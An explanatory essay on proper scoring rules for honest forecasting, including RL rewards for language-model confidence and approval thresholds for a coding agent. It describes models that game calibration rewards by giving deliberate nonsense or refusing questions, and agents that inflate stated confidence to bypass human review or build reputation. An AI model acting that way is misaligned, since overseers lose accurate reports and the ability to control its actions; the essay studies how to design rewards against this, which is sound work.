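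Forecasters who can influence the event have a stronger incentive to do so in a contest than under an ordinary score. Suppose two employees both know that a launch has a 90% chance of being on time. If one secretly makes it late and reports 0%, they gain 0.81 at the expense of the colleague who reports 90%. Under the ordinary Brier score, the same sabotage gains 0.09. A reader of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* raised a similar case, in which a forecaster bribes a presidential candidate to drop out and then bets on the opponent. Hudson agreed that this is possible, but replied that predictive models can, by default, only predict. That reply doesn't apply to AI systems that also carry out tasks.

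### Splitting the task between two experts

When Hudson presented an early version of the idea, Caspar Oesterheld suggested a simpler way to use two experts. One expert recommends an action and is paid in proportion to how well it turns out for the principal. The other then forecasts the result and receives an ordinary proper score. The forecaster has no influence over the decision, so the score creates no incentive to steer it. Both experts still have reason to be honest even if they have different information.

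Hudson replied that the zero-sum method doesn't require the principal to specify a utility function. Oesterheld answered that his scheme doesn't need one in advance either, since the principal only has to judge the one outcome that occurs. Under the zero-sum method, she has to compare whole probability distributions, which may be much harder. Hudson thought it safer to let people see the forecasts and choose for themselves than to reward an expert for producing outcomes they rate highly.

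The one clear advantage Oesterheld found in the zero-sum method is that it works for a wider range of preferences. Unlike a payment for a recommendation, it can serve the shopkeeper who would rather toss a coin between two sites than choose either outright. The experts only have to forecast the result of each option, including the coin toss, and she can rank the forecasts however she likes.

| Method | Forecasters | Outcomes needed | Main requirement |
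|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence pay | One | At least two for each action taken | The outcomes are independent and equally likely |
| Zero-sum contest | Two or more | One | The forecasters have the same information |
| Separate recommendation and forecast | Two | One | The principal can judge how good the outcome was |
| Payment divided by the probability of the choice | One | One | Every action has a known chance of selection |

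A hospital with hundreds of similar patients could reward a single forecasting model by divergence, plus a small bonus for each patient who survives. A shopkeeper opening one shop can't do this and would need a second expert. If the second expert knows less than the first, splitting the task so that the better-informed expert makes the recommendation is safer than having the two compete.

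## Rewarding AI models for stating their confidence

Researchers now train language models to answer a question and state how likely the answer is to be right. Ordinary training on maths or factual questions gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong guess is not penalised and the model gets no reward for indicating that it is guessing. Adding a proper scoring rule for the stated confidence rewards the model for reporting low confidence when its answer is likely to be wrong.

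The model forecasts whether its own answer is correct, so it can influence the outcome through what it writes. It may be unable to make its answer to a hard question more likely to be right, but it can always make an answer wrong by writing nonsense.

### Why a confidence score alone rewards wrong answers

Suppose a model's best answer has probability q of being right. Under the Brier score alone, a model that gives this answer and honestly states its confidence as q has an expected reward of −q(1 − q), which is −0.21 if q is 70%. On any question, the model can instead earn 0, the highest possible reward, by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0%. This is as much as it would earn for an answer that is certain to be right.

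In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on two sets of maths problems and two sets of questions about supplied texts. When the only reward was the Brier score or the logarithmic score, the model got fewer than one answer in a thousand right at every level of difficulty. When it was rewarded only for correctness, it got between 21% and 95% right.

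Teaching the model to answer well first does not prevent this. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trained a model for correctness and then continued with only the confidence reward. The reward rose while the responses became much shorter, and the model learned to refuse questions or give trivial answers.

### Adding a reward for being right

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the two rewards together. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model receives

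y − (p − y)².

A model that states confidence p in its answer receives a reward of 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong. These match the payments in Othman and Sandholm's quadratic rule for an expert whose forecast decides the action. Under both rules, honest reporting maximizes the expected reward, which is q² when the true probability of success is q. If the model can choose between an answer with a 70% chance of being right and one with a 40% chance, honest reports earn 0.49 and 0.16 on average. Deliberate nonsense reported with zero confidence earns 0, so the model never gains by choosing it.

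The correctness reward must be at least 1 to remove every incentive to fail, as with other outcome bonuses added to the Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that some finite reward is enough for any proper rule that limits how much more a wrong answer can score than a right one with the same stated confidence. (The derivative in their proof has sign errors, but their condition is correct.) If the developer doubles the weight on the Brier score and leaves the correctness reward at 1, an honest model's expected reward is 2q² − q, where q is its chance of being right. This is negative for q between 0 and 50%, so the model does better to give up on those questions.

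The logarithmic score has no such bound. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, correctness plus the logarithmic score gives an honest answer an expected reward of

0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.31,

compared with 0 for a deliberate error. Tan and colleagues calculate that giving up pays whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%, so the model would throw away many answers that are more likely right than wrong.

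Tan and colleagues also tested a smaller weight on the logarithmic score, 1/ln 202 or about 0.19, which almost removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A deliberate error then raises the model's expected reward only if its chance of answering correctly is below about 1.3%, and the increase is less than 0.001. Treating any confidence below 1/203 as 1/203 removes this increase too.

### An exam with a random penalty

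Tan and colleagues connect these rewards to a kind of exam that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models. A right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. If t is 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

Suppose the student writes an answer and states a confidence p, and the examiner then draws t at random and counts the answer only if p is above t. The student should state the true chance of being correct, because the answer then counts exactly when its expected mark is positive. If t has density 2(1 − t), which makes low values more common than high ones, the average mark equals the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Giving up never helps, because an honest student's expected mark is never lower than the mark for an answer that doesn't count.

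Other ways of drawing t give other safe rewards. If every value of t is equally likely, the student's average reward is p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. A model with an 80% chance of being right then loses about 0.039 by claiming 90% and about 0.019 by claiming 70%. Under the Brier score, it would lose 0.01 in either case. This reward would suit a developer who considers overconfidence more dangerous than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues found that rewards with heavier penalties for overconfidence generally produced less overconfident models, except in one run where many responses were in the wrong format.

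### What the models learned

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a somewhat larger model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often be unsure. They trained other copies on 15,000 maths problems. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers across the groups.

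| Training reward | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Maths: correct | Maths: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the researchers asked the HotpotQA model trained for correctness to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

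The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. On six other question sets, the HotpotQA model trained with the combined reward had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 when trained for correctness alone and 0.40 with no training. An error of 0.21 is still too large for anyone who wants to act on the stated confidence. On maths, a second model trained only to judge the first one's answers was as well calibrated as the model trained with the combined reward and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this approach requires running two models.

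Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit an unsafe reward in practice. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a similar version of HotpotQA, and the chance of being right below which a deliberate error earns more reward on average than trying to answer correctly.

| Reward | Deliberate error pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
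| Correctness plus Brier | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic | 1.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Correctness plus 2 × Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The damage closely matches what the theory predicts. The reward with the higher threshold did more harm, and accuracy fell by a larger proportion on hard questions, where the model was more often below the threshold. With the doubled Brier score, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer might miss this, because overall accuracy can still rise during training if the model improves on the questions it attempts.

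On the first set of maths problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy almost to zero. On the second, the doubled Brier score made little difference to accuracy and the logarithmic score lowered it by 2 to 6 percentage points. A successful trial run is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe, whereas checking the formula takes only a few lines of calculation. Even a safe formula doesn't guarantee good training. The reward based on equally likely exam penalties never gives the model an incentive to make errors, but it reduced accuracy on easy questions in the first set from 53% to 33%.

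Like Othman and Sandholm's rule, the combined reward gives little incentive to improve when success is unlikely. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 when only correctness is rewarded. A developer who mainly wants progress on hard problems can increase the correctness reward to 2, so that the same improvement adds 0.13.

Later work keeps the correctness reward and adds to it. *CALIBER* (2026) has the model state its confidence before and after reasoning, and weights correctness and each of the two confidence scores equally. It keeps the correctness reward because a model could otherwise earn a high calibration reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on the same reward to train models that reason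 about a distribution of answers.

### Scoring the confidence after fixing the answer

The logarithmic score is safe on its own if the model can't change the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) splits each training case into two steps. The model first writes an answer. The training program then treats this answer as part of the question and rewards only the words that state the model's confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The model gets no reward for writing a worse answer, because the reward applies only to the second step.

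Training Llama 3 8B in this way on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, reduced its calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. On medical exam questions, which the model had not trained on, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. The error did not fall on a set of common-sense questions.

Damani and colleagues object that rewarding calibration alone can lead models to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, and cite an earlier version of this work as an example. The objection applies to *Confidence Before Answering*, where the model still wrote its answers under the confidence reward, but not to a two-step procedure that fixes the answer first. The two-step procedure doesn't improve the answers, so the developer has to train for correctness separately. Picking the best of several models by their confidence scores alone would again favour a model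 that is reliably wrong.

*ConfTuner* (2025) also trains only the statement of confidence, but it uses a version of the Brier score and no reinforcement learning. The loss depends on the probability the model gives to each confidence level it could state, and is lowest when the model puts all of that probability on the level nearest to its true chance of being right.

In long answers, the model can also influence its score by choosing what to say. For example, it can write a biography that includes only facts it is sure of. *LoVeC* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward for the confidence attached to each statement in a long text, and adds rewards for being informative and for using the right format to maintain the text's quality.

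### When confidence also wins permission to act

A developer may use a model's stated confidence to decide what the model is allowed to do. Suppose a company's coding agent proposes changes to its software and states the chance that each will work. If the company accepts a change without human review, it saves £400 if the change works and loses £600 if it is faulty. If it sends the change to a reviewer, it neither gains nor loses money. Skipping review breaks even when the change has a 60% chance of working, since 0.6 × £400 = 0.4 × £600.

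Permission may be valuable to the agent, for example because its training rewarded finished tasks. Its payoff is then

score + v if the company approves,

where v is the value of approval in units of the score. Suppose the score is the Brier score and v is 0.04. If the company approves every change with a stated chance of at least 60%, an agent whose change has a 50% chance of working will claim 60%. The exaggeration costs it 0.1² = 0.01 and wins approval worth 0.04. The agent will do the same for any change with a chance above 40%, and at 40% the company loses £200 on average.

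This assumes that the company scores the report even after refusing permission, perhaps by having a reviewer test the change. If the company scored only approved changes, a refusal would also spare the agent the Brier penalty, which would change the agent's incentives.

### Charging the expert for the decision

Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* gives a way to elicit honest forecasts from any expert who cares about the decision. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and wants the mayor to rent it. The mayor can pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the chosen venue is worth to the forecaster. The deduction cancels the forecaster's interest in the venue, so only the score affects what the forecaster gains, and an honest forecast is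 best.

Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty optimal only if it equals a proper score minus the expert's own value for the decision taken. So whenever the company approved a change, it would deduct 0.04 from the agent's score. The principal doesn't have to reveal how she will decide, as long as she announces the score and promises the deduction. With a human expert, she may also have to add a fixed fee, because the expert could otherwise expect to lose money by taking part.

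The principal has to know what each decision is worth to the expert. If she knows each value only to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if she always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. Under the Brier score, a gain of 0.01 is enough to offset the expected loss from misreporting by ten percentage points. But the expert benefits from lying only if it changes the decision, so the expert lies only when the honest forecast is close to the principal's break-even point, where the wrong decision does her little harm. Boutilier suggests choosing a score whose curve G bends most sharply near that point, so that lies there lower the expert's expected score more.

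A company could make this deduction during training if it controls the agent's reward. If another firm trained the agent, the company can't make the deduction, because a finished model has no money to take it from.

### Raising the threshold

The company can also leave the score alone and change the approval rule. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, by Lovén and Tarkoma, shows that the best approval rule always gives some agents a reason to misreport. To make the right decisions, the company has to refuse everything below 60% and approve everything above it, and this abrupt change gives some agents near 60% a reason to misreport their confidence.

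A gentler rule would distort reports less but lead to worse decisions. Suppose the company approves each change with a probability equal to the agent's stated chance that it will work. Under the Brier score, the agent then adds v/2, or two percentage points, to every report. The company can subtract two points to recover the agent's actual estimate, but it would still approve nearly a third of the changes that have a 30% chance of working.

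Perfect decisions are still possible if the company allows for the exaggeration. It should set the threshold at the report that would cost a break-even agent exactly the value of approval. Under the Brier score, this is

0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8.

| True chance of working | Cost of claiming 80% | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0900 | 50% | Refuse |
| 59% | 0.0441 | 59% | Refuse |
| 65% | 0.0225 | 80% | Approve |
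| 75% | 0.0025 | 80% | Approve |
| 90% | not needed | 90% | Approve |

An agent with a chance below 60% would have to exaggerate by more than 20 points to get approval. This would lower its expected score by more than approval is worth, so it reports honestly and the company refuses. An agent with a chance between 60% and 80% claims 80%. The company therefore approves exactly the changes it would approve if it knew the true chances.

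Instead of jumping at 80%, the probability of approval can rise in a straight line from zero at a report of 70% to certainty at 80% without changing the decisions. With a less steep line, some agents whose confidence is above 60% would report less than 80% and sometimes be refused. Lovén and Tarkoma show that a slightly less steep line does very little harm, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

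However, these agents all report 80%, so the stated figures between 60% and 80% are lost. This doesn't matter if the company uses the report only to grant permission, but it does if someone else relies on the number, such as a clinician reading a triage score or an insurer setting a premium. Averaging several reports doesn't help, because they all err in the same direction. When others rely on the number, the deduction is better than the higher threshold.

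The agent also writes the changes it proposes, so the Brier score alone would again reward deliberate failure. A change with a 65% chance of working earns the agent an average of −0.2275 − 0.0225 + 0.04 = −0.21, while a useless change with a stated chance of 0% earns 0. The company can add a reward of 1 for each change that works. The expected penalty for exaggerating remains (p − q)², so the 80% threshold still sorts the changes correctly, and the agent now earns more from changes that are more likely to work.

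### What the overseer has to know

To set the threshold, the company needs to know its own break-even point, the scoring rule and v. It doesn't need to know how often the agent's changes work, because the threshold depends only on how much an agent at the break-even point would lose by lying.

An error in v leads to wrong decisions. With the threshold at 80%, the company approves every change whose true chance of working is above 0.8 − √v. If v is really 0.09 instead of 0.04, it approves changes with a chance as low as 50%. If v is really 0.01, it refuses good changes with chances between 60% and 70%. If fewer than 60% of the changes reported at exactly 80% work, the threshold is too low. But the threshold can be too low even when 60% or more of them work, because better changes in the same group can raise its success rate.

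The right threshold also depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, with approval again worth 0.04, it is about 73%. A company that kept the 80% threshold would refuse every change with a chance between 60% and about 68%.

No threshold works if the value of approval, v, is more than 0.4² = 0.16, which is what an agent at the break-even point of 60% loses by claiming 100%. If v is 0.25, agents with chances as low as 50% will claim certainty. The company can then approve a random 64% of the changes reported at 100% and refuse everything else. This lowers the value of claiming certainty to 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16 and so keeps out changes below 60%, but the company also refuses more than a third of the good ones. A better solution, if the company can do it, is to put more weight on accuracy in the agent's training, which lowers v. Doubling the weight would reduce v from 0.04 to 0.02,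 for example, and lower the threshold from 80% to about 74%.

Lovén and Tarkoma concede that v is a property of the agent's training and that the overseer can only estimate it. Their model also covers only a single decision, while a deployed agent asks for permission many times. The agent might accept a loss on one report to build a reputation that makes later approvals easier.
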